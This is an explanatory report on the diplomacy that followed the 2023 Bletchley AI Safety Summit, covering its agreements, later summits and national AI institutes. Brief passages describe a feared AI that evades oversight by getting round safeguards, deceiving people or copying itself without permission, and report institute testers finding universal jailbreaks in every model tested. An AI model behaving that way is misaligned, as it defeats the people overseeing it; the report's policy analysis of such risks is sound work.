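# Follow-up diplomacy after the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit

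## What did governments and companies agree at Bletchley?

The British government held the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a short text, the Bletchley Declaration. On 2 November, a smaller group of governments and leading AI companies backed government-led testing of new models. That day, the UK also launched an institute to carry out such tests, and the governments present agreed to support a scientific report on what these systems can do and what harm they could cause.

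All of these agreements are non-binding. A treaty creates duties in international law, usually after each state has ratified it, and the parties can hold each other to them. A government that ignores a non-binding declaration of intent breaks no law and damages, at most, its reputation. The exact wording therefore matters a good deal, since it is the only standard for judging whether participants have done what they agreed to do.

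### Why the UK called the summit, and who came

The UK government gave its reasons on 4 September 2023. It expected AI to bring growth of up to $7 trillion over ten years, and it argued that the risks cross national borders and so need an international answer. There was a national ambition as well. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted the UK to become the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation, as UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported. The government set the summit five objectives:

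- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need for action;
- a process for continuing international collaboration, including support for national and international frameworks;
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
- areas for joint research, including the evaluation of what models can do and new standards;
- a demonstration of how safe development would allow people everywhere to use AI for good.

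The term "frontier AI" set the scope of everything that followed. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines it as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, differ from "narrow" systems, which developers build for one or a few tasks. The Declaration widened the term to include narrow systems whose capabilities could cause comparable harm. Neither text sets a threshold of computing power or lists specific models. The standard is "today's most advanced models", and it is unclear whether "today" means November 2023 or the present. The term now covers a very large number of models if the standard is fixed at November 2023, but only the newest few if it changes over time.

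The UK focused the summit on two categories of risk. One was misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that no longer act as their makers intend. The UK left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to other forums and to national policy, which drew objections at the time and since.

The UK government, which hosted the two-day summit, put attendance at about 150 people in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Its guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 27 governments besides the UK, 40 companies and industry bodies, 46 academic and civil society organisations, and seven multilateral bodies, among them the United Nations. UKTN counted 20 of the 40 industry organisations as American.

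China's place on the list attracted the most attention. Its government sent Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology, and the list also included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent. Some lawmakers in Sunak's party had criticised the invitation. Sunak responded that any effort on AI safety had to include the leading players, Rappler reported on 2 November 2023.

### What the Declaration contains

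*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with the benefits of AI and the risks it already brings to areas such as housing, employment and justice. It lists fairness, privacy, bias and transparency among the matters that need attention. The governments then warned that frontier AI had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

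The governments traced the potential harm from frontier AI to two sources. People may misuse a model on purpose, or the model may raise "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning it may do something other than what its makers or users want. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also warned that frontier systems may amplify disinformation. They attributed these risks to the fact that nobody fully understands the models' capabilities, which makes them hard to predict. The text does not mention military use.

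The declaration's agenda has two parts. Under the scientific part, governments would identify risks of shared concern, build an evidence-based understanding of them and keep that understanding current as capabilities increase. Under the policy part, they would build "respective risk-based policies across our countries". Each country would make its own policy, and the declaration allows for approaches that may differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks. The policy part also covers more transparency from private developers, metrics for evaluating models, tools for safety testing, and public bodies with the skill to use them.

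To serve this agenda, the governments resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". They gave it no members, headquarters, budget or start date. The network was to include existing collaboration, so on a generous reading the commitment was met the day it was made. It is separate from the network of national AI institutes that governments agreed on in Seoul in May 2024, although people often treat the later network as the fulfilment of the Bletchley commitment.

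The Declaration closes with the sentence "We look forward to meeting again in 2024." The next hosts made somewhat firmer commitments, which the UK government announced in *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to hold the next in-person meeting a year later.

The Declaration's wording commits states to little. The governments "resolve" to do four things: work together, intensify and sustain their cooperation, support the research network and sustain a global dialogue. A government can do all of these indefinitely without reaching any particular result. On company conduct, the governments only encourage "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. The companies were not parties to the Declaration, and the openness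 need only be "context-appropriate".

The Bletchley Declaration uses "as appropriate" three times and "where appropriate" twice. The most significant use is in the undertaking to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, where the phrase qualifies only "act". The Declaration never uses "shall", the usual verb of treaty obligations, and "commit" appears only in a later note that New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. A week after the summit, the British government nonetheless told members of parliament that the Declaration had "committed countries to further collaborate" (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

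The Bletchley Declaration would be hard for a government to break. A government that passed no law, tested no model and spent no money could still say that it was taking part in the dialogue and had judged further action inappropriate for the time being. Only one that withdrew from cooperation entirely would clearly fall short, and even then no body exists to rule that it had.

UKTN (2023), a British technology news site, called the Declaration more a symbolic first step than a roadmap, but considered the signatures of both the United States and China a notable achievement. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* was harsher and pointed to a lack of steps towards regulation. Both judgements fit the text, since the agreement was probably broad and thin for the same reason. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, has argued that enforceable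 AI agreements are politically untenable for the two leading powers. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home. China cannot accept verification that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) and training processes. This analysis concerns a later period, and the American attitude to regulation has changed since November 2023, but both obstacles already existed at Bletchley.

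### The agreement on safety testing

The text of 2 November, a chair's statement that the UK government titled *Safety Testing* (2023), is more practical, and fewer governments joined it. The participants were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The participating companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

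Governments and companies shared the principle that new models should be rigorously assessed for risks to national security, safety and society, both before and after developers put them into use. Developers would remain responsible for devising and conducting their own tests, while governments would "recognise their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". Sunak argued for external evaluation more bluntly in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*: "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework".

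The statement limits governments' role to frontier models "developed within their countries". Eight of the ten companies were American, Mistral AI was French, and Google DeepMind was a London-based subsidiary of an American group. For most of the participating states, the statement therefore mattered more for the test results they might receive from others than for any promise to test models themselves. Governments would plan to share outcomes with countries where the developer would deploy the model, provided they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately".

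The rest is a list of plans. Governments would, "depending on their circumstances", invest in public capacity for testing and research. They would also plan to work out best practices together, explore staff exchanges and secondments, arrange research collaboration, and move towards shared testing methods and, in due course, shared standards. Some of these plans are doubly qualified in the original, which says governments "will plan to" act rather than that they plan to.

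The Chair's Summary describes firmer company commitments on access to models than the testing statement that bears the companies' names. The Summary records that companies agreed to support independent evaluation of the next iteration of their models, and that the UK "welcomed commitments" from companies to let its new institute test models before release. The testing statement contains neither commitment. In it, companies recognise the importance of collaborating on tests, but none undertakes to hand over a model, to do so a given number of weeks before launch, or to delay a launch if the results are bad. The summit's most consequential promise, testing before release, therefore rests on the UK's paraphrase, and UKTN described the arrangement with industry as non-binding.

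China did not join the testing statement. According to early reports, China was absent on the second day, and Rappler wrote that it "did not put its name to the agreement on testing". The Chinese science ministry then said that Wu had attended Thursday's closed meeting, The Japan Times (2023) reported, although Britain had not listed him among the "like-minded" participants and he was not in the group photograph. The ministry declined to say why China had not backed the testing proposal, according to the Reuters dispatch in Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, had said the day before that some sessions were for like-minded countries and that "it might not be appropriate for China to join". It remains unclear whether China refused the text or never had a real chance to accept it. Either way, the cooperation on testing began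 without one of the two leading AI powers.

### The scientific report, the company policies and the UK institute

Three further results came out of the summit or the days around it, and each was more definite than the Declaration.

The governments present agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The UK government set out the terms in *"State of the Science" Report* (2023). A group of leading academics would write the report, advised by a panel with representatives from the participating countries, and the UK would provide the secretariat. It would summarise existing research rather than produce new material, and would make no policy or regulatory recommendations. Publication was due before the next summit. The supporting countries were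 those listed in the Declaration, plus Mexico. The report later became a series, which a later section covers.

Before the summit, on 27 October 2023, the UK published an overview of emerging safety practices, and seven companies published their own safety policies in response: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral AI and xAI, which joined the testing statement six days later, were not among them. According to the Chair's Summary, participants at Bletchley "pushed all frontier AI developers" to develop and publish such policies further. The policies were useful because outsiders could now compare a company's conduct with what it had published. However, they followed no common template, and a company could rewrite its policy at will.

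The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, was to build public capacity for testing models and researching their safety. Its first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due for deployment in 2024. It would also help other countries build their own capacity. The United States announced a sister institute the same week. According to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023), Kamala Harris, then vice president, said the American institute would put into practice the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency.

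The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted the two institutes among the summit's major tangible outcomes in its *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*. This is fair, though they were national decisions for which neither government needed anyone's consent. Sunak had announced the British institute a week before the summit. Other governments varied in how warmly they received it. Singapore agreed to work directly with the new institute on evaluation tools, Canada looked forward to cooperation, and Germany said it was "interestedly taking notice".

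In general, fewer governments took on the more definite commitments. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to the Declaration, ten countries and the EU agreed to the plan on testing, and a single government was responsible for each institute. The scientific report fits this pattern less clearly because it had broad support and a fixed date, though a single government commissioned it and provided the secretariat.

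### What the participants left for later summits

Some people in the room wanted to go considerably further. The Chair's Summary has eight "more ambitious policies" to which participants agreed to return:

- **Law:** several participants said that voluntary commitments would in due course need a legal or regulatory footing, and there was agreement on the need for common, measurable international safety standards.
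- **Proof before release:** in some circumstances governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer has shown it to be safe, so that the model has to pass certain "gates" before deployment.
- **Earlier testing:** governments might test models during training, and they and the companies might develop tools to forecast capabilities before training begins.
- **Accidents:** governments could set standards for how often a system may fail or surprise its users.
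- **Testing in use:** some risks depend on the setting, so AI in critical infrastructure, for example, should have an infallible off-switch.
- **Open-source models:** participants debated whether their particular risks outweigh what they contribute to innovation and transparency.
- **Elections:** several attendees wanted action against the use of models to interfere with votes in the near future.
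- **Equity:** as many people as possible should share in the benefits and have protection from the harms.

The first two of these would have fundamentally changed the Bletchley arrangements, under which a company decides when its model is ready and a government with doubts must find evidence and persuade the company. Under a presumption of danger, the company would have to provide convincing evidence that its model was safe before releasing it. Many countries treat new medicines this way, which requires a regulator with the power to refuse approval.

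The UK wrote the summary as chair and left most speakers unnamed, so it is seldom possible to tell who proposed what or how much support a proposal had. Some positions are public, however. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability", according to the UK government. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, wanted international governance with independent scientists, accepted testing standards, an investigation of every significant incident and an alert system. Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, disagreed, telling reporters that "you've got to start with insight before you do oversight", as Rappler reported. The participants did not make anyone responsible for any of the eight ideas or set dates for them. They agreed to discuss the ideas again, but this did not bind later summits.

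### The objection about present harms

Some participants criticised the summit's choice of scope. According to the Chair's Summary, they suggested that the wider social effects of AI "may themselves pose an urgent threat to democracy, human rights, and equality". The argument is that people already suffer from biased systems and false content, whereas loss of control over an advanced system was still a forecast in 2023. Diplomatic effort that a government devotes to the predicted harm leaves less for the existing ones.

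The UK replied in the same document that work on frontier risks does not exclude work on existing ones, and that participants wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency. It pointed to work on those harms elsewhere, above all in the G7's Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe, whose members were then negotiating a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

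The reply is logically sound, but it does not settle how governments divided their attention, and the record on that is mixed. Nearly all the new undertakings at Bletchley concerned frontier AI. The main exception was an £80 million programme for responsible AI in Africa, which the UK, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others announced together. But the UK gave its institute a remit that ranged from bias and misinformation to loss of control. Frontier risks were supposedly graver, yet they received a declaration, while the subjects left to the Council of Europe were on their way to a treaty.

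In *The AI distraction machine*, Geoff Mulgan (2026) also criticises the Bletchley summit, calling it a prime example of distraction. He argues that the leading technology companies favour interesting but low-impact initiatives, including work on the safety of foundational models, nearly always as an alternative to legislation. The Declaration's wording and the postponement of legal rules to later meetings give this some support. As an account of motive it fits Bletchley less well, because a government initiated the summit and the EU took part while still negotiating its own AI Act. Attendance evidently did not stop participants from legislating or require them to.

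### The undertakings, and four tests of an institution

The table below lists the commitments on frontier safety. The participants set dates for the next meetings, the scientific report and the UK institute's first milestone, but no other measures of success, so the last column gives a proposed measure for each commitment.

| Who | What they undertook | What would count as delivery |
|---|---|---|
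| 28 countries and the EU | Build and sustain a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks | Regular joint assessments that governments use in their decisions |
| Countries at the summit, with the UK as commissioner | Support a "State of the Science" report before the next summit | Publication on time, and a secretariat and funds for further editions |
| 28 countries and the EU | Build their own risk-based policies, including testing tools and public capacity | Laws or standing programmes that cover frontier models |
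| 28 countries and the EU | Support an inclusive research network on frontier AI safety | Known members, joint work and someone who pays for it |
| 28 countries and the EU, with South Korea and France as hosts | Meet again and continue the dialogue | Further summits that check earlier promises and take up the postponed ideas |
| Ten countries and the EU | Invest in public testing capacity, depending on circumstances | Public bodies with staff who can evaluate a frontier model |
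| Ten countries and the EU | Plan to share results, exchange staff and work towards common methods and standards | Results that cross borders, and methods that several countries use |
| AI companies at the summit, on the UK's account | Support independent testing of their next models, including before release | Access early enough, and deep enough, to affect a release |
| Seven companies, with pressure on the rest | Publish safety policies and develop them further | Current policies that outsiders can check against conduct |
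| United Kingdom | Set up an institute and have evaluations ready for the next generation of models | Tests of models that developers released in 2024 |

A promise may lead to much activity without creating anything that outlasts the officials who made it. In October 2026, after President Donald Trump and six technology companies had signed an accord on "super intelligence", VicNews' *Why a decade of AI safety promises keep failing to bite* (2026) asked why such promises still have so little effect. Four tests help distinguish an institution from a written promise.

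A **mandate** is a defined task that someone with authority has given the body in writing. A statute is the strongest form, because only a legislature can undo it. A ministerial decision or an executive order also counts, but a successor can cancel it quickly. The mandate should also specify whether the body may impose requirements on companies or only make requests.

The body has dedicated staff and a budget that runs beyond the current year. A network whose members lend a few hours of their officials' time meets this test weakly, if at all.

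A body that tests AI needs access to models for its other resources to be of any use. It matters when the testers receive a model, whether they can examine it without its safeguards, and whether they have a right to it or depend on the developer's goodwill. This criterion applies less strictly to a body that only reviews published research, because the access it needs is to companies' unpublished evidence.

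An institute survives a change of government if it largely continues its work, whether or not it keeps its name. Both institutes announced in the week of the summit soon faced such a change, as Sunak left office in July 2024 and the administration in which Harris served ended in January 2025.

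## What did the later summits do with the Bletchley agenda?

After Bletchley, governments met in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026, and Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027. They have kept the promise to continue meeting, but the subject of the meetings has changed considerably. Ministers in Seoul described some dangers of frontier AI more precisely than the Bletchley Declaration had, but the declaration that governments adopted in New Delhi does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

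### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in person on the second, China Daily reported. The summit's name no longer included the word "safety", and the leaders now treated safety as one of three "interrelated goals", alongside innovation and inclusivity.

The two sessions produced separate agreements, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reprinted in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU, the same group that had backed the Bletchley statement on safety testing, adopted the Seoul Declaration. It is fairly general, and the leaders did not name a specific danger from frontier AI in it. They wanted national AI rules that work together and follow a risk-based approach, supported the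 creation of AI safety institutes, and took note of the safety commitments that 16 companies made that day. In an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, they set out their aim of creating a network of institutes.

In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised two ways in which frontier AI could pose "severe risks". A model might meaningfully help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight, for example by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. At Bletchley, governments had referred more loosely to "unintended issues of control", whereas the Seoul wording is specific enough for evaluators to test. The Seoul description of severe risks is also narrower, since it omits cybersecurity, a special concern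 at Bletchley.

The most concrete undertaking in Seoul was to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe if nobody took measures to reduce them. Ministers planned to do this with companies, academics and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. They listed what an assessment might consider: what the model can do and tends to do, how well its safeguards withstand attack, how people might use or misuse it, and how widely it would spread.

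British ministers described this more firmly. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, compared these thresholds to the levels of risk that companies were to set, beyond which they would not release a model. The comparison is inexact, because a company that sets such a level also says what will happen when a model reaches it. The ministers promised proposals but did not say what a government would do about a model that exceeded a threshold.

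Governments do not appear to have agreed on any thresholds. The deadline was the Paris summit, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration a year later contains a threshold or mentions the plan. Officials may have drafted proposals that never reached a summit text, or continued the work in private, but publicly the plan lapsed without any government announcing that it had dropped it.

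The Seoul summit broadened the Bletchley agreement on testing but slightly weakened it. The number of countries recognising a government role in external evaluations rose from ten to 27, with the EU included both times. But the Bletchley group had written of "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", whereas the Seoul ministers recognised their role in "promoting" them, which a government can do without any evaluation taking place. Ministers also planned to share evaluation datasets "as appropriate" and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing.

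China sent representatives of its government, companies and universities to Seoul. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) noted that China took part in the ministers' session but did not join the agreement. The UK government said that China had engaged in the discussions on safety, but did not explain why it had not signed. The most detailed summit text on frontier risk, like the Bletchley testing statement, therefore does not include one of the two leading AI powers.

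### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The leaders in Seoul had already used the new name in May 2024, before Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025.

"Action" mainly meant starting projects. The full statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) describes "concrete actions to advance the public interest and to bridge digital divides". The participants launched a platform and incubator for public interest AI to support shared data, models, talent and computing power. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and they wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. France and India also treated governance as much broader than testing frontier models. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, co-chairs Singh and Verdier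 write that a preparatory group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months and adopted a "broad lens". Safety frameworks were one of its topics, which ranged from technical standards to public policies.

The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. The UK had left misinformation to other forums when it set the scope of the Bletchley summit, but in Paris it became the only specific risk that governments undertook to address, and they dropped weapons and loss of control from the text.

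The Canadian copy of the Paris summit statement lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64, possibly because others joined later. China and India signed. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Of the 27 countries that backed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are also missing from the Canadian list.

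The UK and the United States had different reasons for not signing the Paris statement. A British government spokesperson said the UK agreed with much of it but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and included too little on the harder questions of national security. The United States objected that "excessive regulation" could stifle AI, according to South Asia Times' *58 countries except US,UK sign Paris Summit statement for inclusive AI* (2025). US Vice President JD Vance made that argument in his speech to the summit and said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety.

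The text supports the British objection. The statement does not mention national security, and on governance it calls for "a global reflection" and supports a dialogue at the United Nations. The text gives less support to the American objection, because the signatories did not agree to regulate anything. The United States was more plausibly objecting to the direction of policy, above all in Europe, than to particular clauses, although it may have disliked the references to market concentration and consumer protection.

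A finished draft existed before the summit, so the lack of one could not have made either refusal a surprise to the organisers. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that EU member states had voted to endorse the statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. The procedure's title classes the text as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument.

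### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first of the series in the Global South, from 16 to 21 February 2026. Governments organised the New Delhi Declaration around seven "chakras", or pillars (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026): access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, human capital, and energy efficiency.

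Most pillars come with a voluntary initiative, such as a charter on access to AI resources or a network of scientific institutions. The governments mostly "take note of" these initiatives, which does not oblige them to join or pay for any. The text is a few pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

The declaration comes closest to the Bletchley agenda in its pillar on secure and trusted AI. There, governments say a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important, and they favour industry-led voluntary measures and policies that enable innovation. They also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, an online collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices that anyone may use. The collection could help a small country test a model for local use, but it gives nobody access to an unreleased model. The declaration does not mention frontier AI, national institutes or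 any earlier summit.

The number of endorsers grew after the meeting. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that India announced 88 at the close, which the IT minister broke down as 86 countries and two international organisations. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU. The foreign ministry's list has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Iran.

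The American signature on the New Delhi Declaration is easier to understand when the text is compared with the Paris statement. The declaration omits market concentration, human rights and gender equality, which the Paris statement mentioned, and adds respect for national sovereignty and a preference for voluntary measures by industry. The UK's change is harder to explain, because it had found too little on national security in the Paris statement and a year later endorsed a text with even less on safety.

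As in Paris, the negotiations were largely finished before the delegates arrived. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft of 10 February that EU delegations received, matches the final version almost word for word, with placeholders for the countries' names.

Companies made separate promises on 19 February. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among them, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* describes two commitments. Companies would produce evidence about jobs, skills and productivity from anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, and they would strengthen evaluations of AI systems across languages and cultural settings.

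The second commitment does continue work from Seoul, where ministers had asked for testing methods that account for cultural and linguistic diversity. This work can matter for safety because a model whose safeguards work well in English may behave worse in Hindi or Swahili. But neither commitment, as reported, requires a company to test for weapons-related capabilities or to hold back a dangerous model. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) accurately described the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments", though no summit in the series has produced a binding commitment.

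### Plans for Geneva, June 2027

The New Delhi Declaration does not mention another summit, but the next two already had hosts. Swiss President Guy Parmelin announced during the meeting that Geneva would host the 2027 summit, and the United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

As of late November 2026, the Geneva summit is scheduled for 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo exhibition centre, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Safety is thus back on the announced agenda, but the phrase refers to how people use AI, and it is unclear whether governments will discuss the dangers of new models before release. The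 Federal Council, Switzerland's government, appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the summit. The Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs.

Swiss politicians disagree about how ambitious the summit should be. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reported that Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, wants a joint declaration that governments would develop further in the Emirates a year later. He favours minimal regulation of AI and would let companies set many of the standards for its trustworthy use. According to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026), he would rather host AI ministers than heads of state because he expects more concrete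 discussions from them.

Members of every parliamentary group in the National Council, Switzerland's lower house, have asked for the summit to focus on extreme risks and produce verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. One of them, the Green politician Gerhard Andrey, proposes in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* an international basis for handling extreme risks, like those that exist for nuclear energy and for banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. He also wants independent testing capacity, for which Switzerland could use its national test institute for cybersecurity. Andrey writes that the Federal Council, hesitant at first, now recommends that parliament accept a motion to this effect. As a sponsor of the motion, he has an interest in presenting it as a success.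 The published summit agenda has not changed to match the motion.

### The texts compared

The table sets the summit texts beside the Bletchley Declaration. Geneva is missing because its governments have yet to publish a draft.

| Text | Countries | Catastrophic or severe harm | Testing of models | Risk thresholds | Next meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 and the EU | Yes, "serious, even catastrophic" | Yes, tools and public capacity for it | No | Yes, in 2024 |
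| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 and the EU | No | Only in the annex | No | Yes, in France |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 and the EU | Yes, "severe risks", with examples | Yes, external evaluations and shared guidelines | Yes, a plan to identify them | Yes, in France |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 and the EU | No | No | No | Other AI events, but not the next summit |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 and the EU | No | Only benchmarks and tools in a voluntary collection | No | No |

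### Dilution, or a wider table?

Critics say the later hosts diluted the safety agenda. The journalist Krishnamurthy (2025) wrote in *AI Action Summit* that the Paris meeting had sidelined discussion of AI's risks. The summit texts support this criticism, and the New Delhi Declaration moves even further away from safety. The texts after Seoul omit severe harm and thresholds and contain almost nothing on testing. South Korea and the UK had already widened the agenda in 2024, and France had chosen the name of its summit while Joe Biden was still president, so the change of government in Washington can't fully explain the shift.

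A more favourable account is that a broader agenda brought in countries with little stake in frontier models and kept the major powers talking. Point Zero Forum's *From Bletchley to Geneva*, an announcement for a conference panel, describes the series as one of "expanding ambition". The endorsements give this account some support. The number of endorsing countries has more than tripled since Bletchley. The New Delhi Declaration is also the first text in the series since Bletchley that both China and the United States have endorsed, because China did not endorse the Seoul agreements and the United States did not endorse the Paris statement. Of the 27 countries in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, all but Nigeria and Türkiye have endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

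The number of signatories is a poor measure, though, because a host that invites far more governments will probably collect more signatures whatever the text says. The UK invited a small number of governments to Bletchley, whereas participants from over 100 countries came to Paris.

The United States and China both accepted the phrase about catastrophic harm at Bletchley in 2023, so governments can agree on a text that mentions severe risk. A wide agenda can also include frontier risk. At Seoul, ministers from Kenya, Indonesia, Rwanda and elsewhere signed a statement that covered biological weapons as well as access, energy use and skills. The breadth of the agenda may have helped to bring the United States, the UK and China back into one text in 2026, but it does not explain why that text left out severe risk altogether. More likely, the governments that mattered most no longer wanted such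 language, or did not want it enough to press the host.

The record is similar for the eight ambitious policies that participants at Bletchley had agreed to revisit. Equity became the main subject in New Delhi. Open-source models also came up again, but in Paris and New Delhi governments wrote only about their benefits. At Bletchley, the question had been whether the risks of these models outweigh their benefits. None of the later texts contains a presumption that a model is dangerous until its developer shows otherwise, a standard for accidents, or a plan for governments to test models during training.

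## Which national AI institutes were created, and what can they do?

The UK and the United States announced AI institutes in the week of the Bletchley summit, and both still exist under other names. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, India, Australia and Canada have since set up or announced their own, and China has a looser counterpart. Almost all of them study AI models and test them when the developer agrees. They cannot demand access to a model, stop a release or fine anyone. The EU's AI Office is the exception, but its powers come from EU legislation, not from anything governments agreed at Bletchley.

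### The UK AISI

UK AISI began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, led the taskforce and stayed on when the government turned it into the institute that November. Starting with money and a leader gave the institute a head start over most of its later counterparts.

It is probably the best-funded body of its kind. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts its annual budget at about £66 million and mentions £240 million from the government in 2025. These figures are compatible if the £240 million covers about three and a half years. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AFP didn't say what period the money covers, so it is unclear how much the annual budget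 will rise.

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. Several of its leaders have close ties to government. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, came from OpenAI and also advised the prime minister on AI. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

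Until July 2026 the institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that month, abolished the department. He moved the institute and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reported that AI regulation went to the enlarged business department. The officials who test models now work closer to the prime minister, but in a different department from those who would write rules for AI companies.

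UK AISI has no statutory powers, so its influence depends on what it finds and who listens. In December 2025 it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised the findings. The models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Safeguards had also improved. The institute's testers had once needed only minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, but needed several hours with a later generation of models. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The report made no policy recommendations.

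A developer may disregard an institute's findings. When UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI was free to decide whether its fix was good enough, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out.

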